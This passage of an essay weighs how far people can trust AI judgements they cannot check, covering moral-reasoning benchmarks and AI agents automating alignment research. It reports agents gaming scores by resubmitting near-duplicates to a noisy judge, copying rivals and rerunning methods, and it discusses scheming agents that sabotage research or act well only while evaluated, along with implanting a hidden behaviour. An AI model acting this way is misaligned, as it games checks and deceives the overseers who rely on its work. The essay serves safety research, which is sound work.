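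These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. The irrelevant details may not explain the whole drop, because the new scenarios also differed from the published ones in other ways. For example, the models could have seen the published scenarios in training. The lay answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario.

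The philosophers' answers did no better than lay people's on any task. Perhaps a philosophy degree doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or lay raters can't recognise better answers. If they can't, the experiment measured what convinces lay people, which is only a proxy for good moral reasoning.

For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each moral dilemma, such as considerations that a good analysis should mention, and an automated judge checked models' answers against the lists. Even the best models fell well short of meeting all the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this was because the models were asked to respond to the dilemmas, while the philosophers were asked to list criteria. When they asked models to write lists of criteria too, three leading models covered 83.6–89.0% of what the philosophers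 had included, compared with about 70% in their ordinary answers. The models' lists also contained many considerations that the philosophers had left out.

Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, which is a good reason to distrust the earlier low scores.

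But their results don't show that models judge well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, fairly old model, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' criteria, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In ordinary answers, it scored 53.5% and Gemini scored 71.9%. So listing considerations seems easy even for weak models. A referee could list the pigs' suffering, the patients who need valves and the alternatives to animal testing, and still give one of them far too much weight.

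For most hard moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether a model is *reasonable* instead of looking for a single right answer. A reasonable model avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, can justify its verdicts, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Three-quarters of the papers they surveyed instead compared models' verdicts with some reference answer. Testers would still need to know which verdicts are unacceptable and whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, and none of the 69 papers tested the latter. Testers can more easily measure whether a model treats similar cases alike.

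### Consistency as evidence

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) measured consistency in nine frontier models, each acting as an agent in three simulated jobs. In one, the model detects a leak at a chemical plant. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, it has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it has to choose whether to answer a customer's question about data directly or just link to the privacy policy. The researchers regard both choices in each job as defensible.

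They propose four conditions for a coherent policy:

- **Stability:** rewording the situation doesn't change how often the model acts.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the model may change its choice at some point, but it doesn't switch back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** the model nearly always makes the same choice when the situation is identical.
- **Pareto viability:** if one option is better for everyone affected and the authorities permit it, the model chooses it.

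To test the first three, they wrote five versions of each scenario at each of five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. For the leak, the stakes ranged from a contained spill to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. No model met the conditions in all three jobs, and doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. Rewording a scenario without changing the stakes changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points.

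Rewording a case can expose an unreliable judge without an answer key, as in the earlier test for sycophancy. Suppose the agent enters the code in 99% of runs with one wording and in none with another. Averaged over the two wordings, it is wrong about half the time, whether it ought to enter the code (50.5%) or wait (49.5%). If both choices are acceptable, neither is a mistake, but a trivial change in wording still decided whether the leak continued.

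The 99-point shift is the largest that Libert and colleagues found, not a typical one, and they chose close dilemmas, where a small influence is most likely to change the outcome. Still, their three scenarios are enough to show that a model's answer to one version of a moral question is a poor guide to what it will do in practice. They are weak evidence for the broader conclusion the researchers suggest, that agents built on language models aren't yet the kind of thing to which "alignment" can meaningfully apply.

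Passing the tests would prove much less than failing them. A model that never acted would be stable, monotonic and decisive, and would fail only the fourth condition, when acting was clearly best. An agent that always did exactly what its instructions allowed would satisfy all four conditions in the chemical plant. It would wait for approval however bad the leak got, enter the code once a manager agreed, and hold back when there was no need to act. But if the manager didn't answer the phone, it would let the spill reach the school.

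Libert and colleagues accept this limitation and call consistency a floor for alignment rather than a target. A utilitarian and a Kantian could each be perfectly consistent and still disagree about the pigs.

Testing for consistency also requires some moral judgement. Everyone agrees that punctuation is morally irrelevant, but philosophers disagree about whether causing a death is worse than allowing one, so a tester who treats the two as equivalent has taken a side. A model could fail that test because it had noticed a real moral difference.

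### The capability and the disposition for human-like philosophy

Carlsmith argues that to behave safely in unfamiliar situations, a model needs both the *capability* and the *disposition* to do philosophy in ways people would endorse on reflection. The referee may be able to predict how thoughtful people would apply "cruel" to the pigs after years of reflection, but still use a simpler concept of its own when it gives its verdict.

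He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability, because a system better than people at every kind of thinking will also be better at this, though it may arrive too late to help with earlier work on AI safety. He worries mainly about disposition, since a model can know how people would reason without reasoning that way itself. The benchmarks mostly test capability. Even a perfect list of moral considerations wouldn't show which ones the referee will rely on when nobody can follow the case.

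Models could often ask people about hard cases. Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example of where this might fail. A very capable model may be able to predict that a person will answer "yes" to one wording of a question and "no" to another. Its choice of wording then partly determines the answer, so asking the person can't settle which kinds of influence are acceptable. Some cases may also be too complicated to explain, or leave no time for a reply.

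Carlsmith doesn't think people have to solve ethics before they build advanced AI. Seeing that a model shouldn't kill everyone takes no subtle philosophy, and people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without permanent disaster. He suggests that developers first build models that avoid obvious wrongs, then use them to work on the subtler problems. But he worries that questions about manipulation can't be postponed, because researchers will be talking to those models throughout.

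The computer scientist Wei Dai is less comfortable with working in stages. He has argued that solving the most visible safety problems can make people feel secure enough to deploy AI while less visible problems, such as its incompetence at philosophy, remain. Better defences against deception might then replace an obvious disaster with one that nobody notices, in which people gradually adopt mistaken values.

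The same thing could happen on a small scale at the agency. Suppose the referee gives bad ethical advice on 30 of every 100 applications. Because its verdicts change with the wording, the agency has an ethics committee review them all, and the committee corrects 20 of the 30, leaving 10 bad decisions. Then the developer makes the referee perfectly consistent and halves its bad advice to 15 applications in every 100. The agency is reassured and disbands the committee. The referee has improved, but the number of bad decisions has risen from 10 to 15.

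Dai's worry depends on how people respond to progress. The agency could avoid this outcome by keeping the committee, but it would need to remember why it had one.

### Borrowing methods from checkable subjects

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The post gives a chance of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. It points out that people seem to know many things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they leave the visible universe. Evolution didn't select people for their skill at philosophy, so such knowledge may come with general intelligence. The stars are a favourable example, though, because well-tested physics predicts that they will still exist. It is less clear what would play the role of physics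 in the case of the pigs.

The post's most developed proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who has also discussed with 80,000 Hours how AI could extend expert advice to subjects that people now treat as matters of judgement. It has three steps:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories.
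2. They test which ways of reasoning work best in subjects where people can check the results, such as mathematics, physics and forecasting.
3. They put philosophical questions to the AIs that did best.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the methods that work best in checkable subjects may not work best in philosophy. A method that readily discards intuitions could do very well in physics, because many people's intuitions about motion are wrong. In ethics, the same method might discard the intuition that pointless suffering is bad and have nothing better to start from.

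The test may also miss differences in method that matter for ethics. Suppose two AIs reason identically about physics, but one treats moral intuitions as evidence and the other ignores them. They will get the same scores in step 2 but may give opposite verdicts on the pigs. The agency has the same problem with its 1,000 reports.

Testing an AI on moral questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, would help. An AI that got those wrong would be a poor guide to harder ones. But a method that merely predicted what most people think would get them right.

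Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan still seems to get about as close to the right answers as possible, and suggests combining the views of several successful AIs and trusting them most where they agree. But AIs trained on much the same human writing might agree because they share its mistakes.

The post also proposes that human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on their conclusions, and that the best of those AIs grade the next generation. This relies on each grader being able to recognise philosophy that is better than its own. People can often do this, since many more can appreciate a great philosopher than can write like one. But an excellent Kantian and an excellent utilitarian might deserve equally high marks, and the grades wouldn't show which of them was right.

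### Accepting a moral verdict on trust

Even if the agency somehow had good reason to think the referee was reliable about ethics, some philosophers would see something wrong with accepting its verdict on the pigs without understanding it. Their debate is about *moral testimony*, or learning what is right or wrong by being told.

Most people take a pharmacist's word that two drugs are dangerous together, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend says so. Discussing a similar case in 2009, Alison Hills argued that the friend's word might provide moral knowledge but not *moral understanding*, which involves grasping why something is wrong and being able to apply those reasons to other cases. People need such understanding to justify their actions to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons.

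Sarah McGrath asks why, if there are moral facts, relying on an expert about them should be any stranger than relying on a pharmacist. One difficulty she raises is identifying the experts. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but there is no such independent check on a person's moral judgement.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014. Someone who has to decide whether to support a war may know that a friend's moral judgement about wars is more reliable than their own. If they insist on deciding for themselves, they are more likely to support an unjust war, and Enoch thinks it would be wrong to take that risk with other people's lives.

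Hills's objection applies to a machine as much as to a friend, because it concerns what the listener lacks. If the agency's director simply accepts the referee's verdict, she can't explain to the laboratory or to protesters why it is right, and she will be no better at judging the next application. That matters more for a public body than for someone choosing dinner, since the people affected by its decisions can fairly demand reasons. She could ask the referee to explain its verdict, and if she understood the explanation, she would no longer be relying on the referee's word alone. But models can be very persuasive, so she might be convinced by an explanation and wrongly think she understood it.

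If the referee were more reliable than the director, Enoch's argument would give her a strong reason to follow the referee anyway, because the patients and the pigs have more at stake than she does. But his argument applies to someone who already has grounds for thinking that the adviser's judgement is better. A friend can earn some of that confidence over years of shared decisions, and a common upbringing makes it more likely that they mean the same thing by "unjust". The director has no such history with the referee. Unless she can independently check its moral judgement, Enoch's argument gives her no reason to prefer its verdict to the ethics committee's.

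## When is it reasonable to rely on a verdict nobody can check?

The agency can also harm people by refusing to use the referee on reports that experts can't check. If a thousand-page report correctly finds that a cheap drug prevents strokes, people will have avoidable strokes every year the agency waits. So the agency has to decide how confident it needs to be before it acts on a verdict, and whether its evidence justifies that much confidence.

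### How confident does the agency need to be?

Let p be the probability that the verdict is right. Let B be the gain from relying on it if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong, both compared with what the agency would otherwise do. On average, relying on the verdict pays if

p × B > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L)

If the gain from relying on a right verdict equals the loss from relying on a wrong one, the probability p that the verdict is right has to be more than 50% to justify relying on it. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, p has to be more than 99%.

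The two verdicts can have different thresholds. Wrongly approving a report might put a harmful drug into hospitals, while wrongly rejecting one might only delay a useful drug by a year. The agency could then reasonably let the referee reject reports but not approve them. The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If a trial that ends in six months will settle the question, relying on the referee now gains only six months, so B is small and the threshold is high.

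The hard part is estimating p. The referee judged all 1,000 new reports in the audit correctly, which showed that it is wrong about at most 0.3% of checkable reports, but not how often it is wrong about uncheckable ones. Researchers have argued about this problem most when discussing a much bigger decision, whether to let AI systems do the research on keeping later AI systems safe.

### A safety assessment written by AI

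*Alignment* research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research. Each generation of agents helps human researchers study the next, and together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Nobody can check the assessment directly, because doing so would give the new agents a real chance to do serious harm.

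Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with no hidden objective could produce a convincing assessment that contains errors nobody notices. The developer would then deploy a dangerous system in good faith. The plan would also fail if the agents sabotaged the research, or if nobody found a way to make the next generation safe, but the paper sets both possibilities aside.

Human research contains unnoticed errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval doesn't remove the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make *alien* mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also recognise authors from subtle features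 of a text, so the test's purpose could leak through wording that seems innocent to a person.

Agents can also write far more than people can read, and hurried reviewers miss more errors. Once agents start to design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it.

### Why ten reports may be worth only two

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume that the persona selection model, the view that training picks out one character for the assistant, is the right way to understand agents. If that assumption is wrong, the evidence from all ten papers fails.

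A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of scheming starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would divide the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But if the correlation between the errors of any two papers is r, then n papers carry the weight of only

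n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. (This is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and all the papers are equally precise, and a rough guide otherwise.)

| Correlation between any two papers | Number of independent papers they are worth | Remaining risk of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | About 4 in a million |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | About 3% |
| 1 | 1 | About 8% |

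With the same ten papers, a developer that needed to be 99% sure would deploy the agent if the correlation were 0.1 but not if it were 0.5. More papers of the same kind would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would provide only as much evidence as two independent papers, and the risk would stay at about 2.7%. So agents' ability to produce thousands of studies is less reassuring than it sounds.

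The correlations in the table are illustrative, and real ones are hard to estimate. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of correlation: agents with the same weights and training, reviewers with the same biases, and studies with the same methods and concepts. Some links are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's activations, but others are hidden. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, for instance, every study that had assumed it couldn't would lose its value at once.

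None of the proposed remedies seems complete. Developers could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but they would then have to trust its choice. They could use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams from safety engineering that show how each conclusion depends on others, but people can draw only the links they know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. This would leave people with much less to read, but if the original conclusions shared an error, the new studies could reproduce it.

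### What AI researchers can do with a score

Agents already do some alignment research, most successfully where a program can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them out and received scores on three to five benchmarks, but never saw the test questions.

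For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The gains largely held up in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks mattered, because methods agents developed against a single benchmark didn't carry over.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

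A check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent ran the same method again to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three.

The methods may also have weakened the models' ability to follow precise instructions. This ability declined in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The study's safeguard against lost ability could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

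Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit measures only faults it can detect. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people can't easily supervise.

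### What happens without a score

The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of computing for its own reasoning, and more for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

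They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent was supposed to design a detector for data that differ from a model's training data. When its first few attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could use the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

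The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their money for reasoning unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. So honesty alone wasn't enough to make these papers good. The AI reviewers' results don't show that they can referee well, because all the drafts they saw were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

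This study was very small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways when it was run on one of the questions.

Another alignment team has let groups of four to six Claude agents compete on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours. Its results suggest that a score can do harm as well as good. In one run, the scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well. But when the team questioned copies of the agents partway through, it found that one had dropped its own work to copy a rival and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky score.

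In a second run, agents had to write an evidence-based essay, and a language model judged it. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. The result was similar when the team repeated the run with a different model. One agent in the repeat started collecting data after a restart, then lost first place and went back to trying to raise its score.

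In the team's most successful run, the official score couldn't guide the agents because their first attempts already got full marks. Their task was to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They invented harder tests and used these to find a better method. The team repeated the run and saw much the same thing. This suggests that agents can sometimes pursue the purpose of a task when the official score leaves no room for improvement. It doesn't show that agents do better without feedback, since their own tests gave them plenty.

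The encouraging results mostly concern a different job from the agency's. The agents in Anthropic's study could try 150 methods and keep the best, but a referee gives one verdict on a thousand-page report and never receives a score.

### When should people defer to AI?

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that if people hand safety research and strategy over to AI, they should use systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He doesn't think the greater speed of stronger systems is a good reason to wait for them. Systems about as capable as the best human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people, so the slow part would be the months people spend preparing and checking the handover.

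Greenblatt's main hope is that the first systems needn't be perfect, because systems that are honest, wise and competent enough will make their successors more so. He calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how easy it is to reach. He thinks the chance that such systems would manage the later risks if the handover starts well is perhaps more than 90%, even with only about a month's lead over rival developers. He also thinks a rushed handover would be extremely dangerous and that more time would be much better.

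To prepare for it, he suggests testing systems on unpublished research and in fields where people are better at judging the results. Developers could also vary the quality of supervision in training and see how much the finished system's behaviour depends on it. But he assumes that somebody has dealt with scheming separately, because a schemer could behave well in all of these tests. Some projects would also take people years to check, even if the system were honest.

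Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) defends handing over to AI in small steps. In his simplified example, an AI that can do three months of a top researcher's work creates and checks one that can do six months' work, which creates one that can do a year's, and so on. Each system has to judge only a slightly more capable one. If the steps are small enough, Clymer argues, the main danger is that a system behaves well while its predecessor is evaluating it and differently afterwards. He therefore thinks people should concentrate on detecting and preventing this deception. Unlike Greenblatt, he doesn't assume that this problem is already solved.

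Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, objected in the discussion of the post that the AI would be trained on bad judgements from the start. He imagined a foundation that wants an AI to tell it when its views about AI are wrong. The foundation holds essay contests for critics, but its judges always give the prize to somebody reassuring. An AI that learned from those judges would be reassuring too. Clymer replied that developers should train the AI to imitate how good thinkers change their minds over time, rather than their current opinions. People could then check whether it responds sensibly to new evidence.

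That seems better than copying present opinions, but someone still has to recognise a sensible response. Other critics asked what developers would do when they detected deceptive reasoning, since training against it might teach the system to hide it. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using another to check whether the training had worked, and agreed this would be tricky.

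Errors could also build up along the chain. If each handover had a 98% chance of preserving good judgement, the chance of preserving it through twenty handovers would be about 67%. Clymer hopes that a varied group of systems would notice and repair one another's faults. This depends on the systems having different faults, which is doubtful if they all descend from one model.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate research. People can examine the *output*, such as a paper, or the *process* that produced it, such as how the AI behaved on questions they could check. Both are easiest when the goal is to raise a number, harder in ordinary science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, and hardest in conceptual work, where people can do little except think about it. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it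 to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. People could keep supervising throughout.

The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found don't count against this part of Carlsmith's argument, because experts easily saw that the agents couldn't do ordinary machine-learning research well. He thinks the standard of evaluation would have to be higher for systems that are scheming than for those that aren't, since schemers might hold back good research or sabotage the kind that people are worst at judging.

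Some critics doubt that this order of work avoids the problem. One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in revenue, while people have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. Developers can also try again when capabilities research fails, but they may not be able to if alignment fails. Capabilities research might therefore always be easier to automate than alignment research.

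*Automation collapse* argues that automation may save less work than it seems to. Suppose an AI designs a training method and experiments suggest that the result is safe. To be properly confident, researchers must either work out afterwards why the method is safe or have good reason to trust the whole process that produced it. If they can trust the process, they have in effect already found a recipe for a capable and safe AI. Working out why the method is safe could still save a great deal of work, since following a good explanation is often much easier than finding one, but it wouldn't help the agency with a report that nobody can follow.

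### Evidence that should change the agency's mind

The agency could test the referee by planting errors in the thousand-page reports themselves. It can't tell whether the original report was sound, but if it adds a fatal mistake on page 600, the altered report is unsound. It can then measure how often the referee approves such unsound reports. This test can't measure wrongful rejections, so a referee that rejected everything would pass. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for alignment research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

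Some questions are answered after the referee has given its verdict, so the agency should record every verdict and check it when the answer is known. If 60 verdicts were checked and all were right, the agency could be about 95% confident that the error rate on such questions was below 5%, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 4.6%. However, claims that are settled quickly may be easier to judge than claims that take forty years. The record also covers only one version of the referee, so the agency should trust it less if the developer retrains the referee.

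Another source's agreement with the referee should count for more if the two would be wrong for different reasons. A second copy of the referee adds almost nothing. A model from another company adds more if it learned from different labels, and a statistician who rebuilds one crucial table by hand may add even more.

The agency should also let the referee decline to answer, and should be suspicious if it never declines to judge a thousand-page report. Suppose the referee is wrong about 50 of 1,000 difficult reports. If it declines to judge 100 of them, including 40 of the 50 it would get wrong, it will be wrong about only 10 of the remaining 900, or 1.1%. This helps only if the referee declines the reports it is likely to misjudge, and it may do that less reliably on reports unlike those in its training.

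The referee's record on audited reports is much better evidence for its verdict on a slightly longer report from the same field, using the same methods, than for its verdict on a machine-written report with an unfamiliar method. The agency could adapt Greenblatt's suggestion by training several referees on labels of different quality, some supplied by hurried students and others by careful experts. If the referees gave nearly the same verdicts on the hardest audited reports, those verdicts would probably not depend on the weaknesses of the people who supplied the labels.

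Being able to undo a decision makes L smaller, which lowers the threshold, though it doesn't make the verdict more likely to be right. The agency may find it easier to reduce L than to raise p.

### Two uses of the referee

Suppose the agency's experts have time to study only a few of the thousand-page reports, and they use the referee's objections to choose which ones. Finding a real mistake is worth five times the cost of a review, so a correct objection brings a net gain of four times that cost. If the objection is wrong, the agency loses the cost of the review. The threshold is 1/(4 + 1), so the agency should use the referee as long as more than 20% of its objections are correct. The experts should also study a few reports that the referee did not object to, because otherwise the agency would never discover the errors that the referee misses.

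Now suppose the agency wants to approve a drug for the whole country because the referee answered "supported". The harm from acting on a wrong verdict would be 99 times the benefit from acting on a right one, so the agency needs to be at least 99% sure the verdict is right.

Assume that 60% of the thousand-page reports are sound and convincing, 15% are unsound but convincing, and 25% are neither. A referee that tracks soundness approves only the 60%. A referee that tracks what convinces experts approves 75%, so a fifth of its approvals are wrong. The earlier test with twenty planted errors raised the chance that the agency's referee tracks soundness from 50% to 89%. Averaging over the two possibilities, an approval is right about 97% of the time, which is very good but not enough for this decision.

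About thirty passes would be enough if the agency knew which proxy it had to rule out. If it also gives an equal starting chance to a proxy that nobody has thought of and that passes every test, the figure after twenty passes falls to about 88% and stays below 90% however many more planted errors the referee catches.

The agency could instead give the drug to 2,000 patients first and watch them closely for a year. If that reduced the possible loss to five times the gain, the threshold would fall to 5/6, or about 83%, and the referee's 88% would be enough. An expert panel that approved every convincing report would be right only 80% of the time, so its approval wouldn't justify even this smaller step. Starting small would help much less if the drug's harm took ten years to appear.

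All of these figures depend on the referee not scheming. A scheming referee could catch every planted error and save its one false verdict for this drug. If the agency thought there was even a 1% chance of that, this risk alone would use up the whole margin for error that a national approval allows. After the trial year, the agency would at least have results from 2,000 patients on which to base its decision about the rest of the country.
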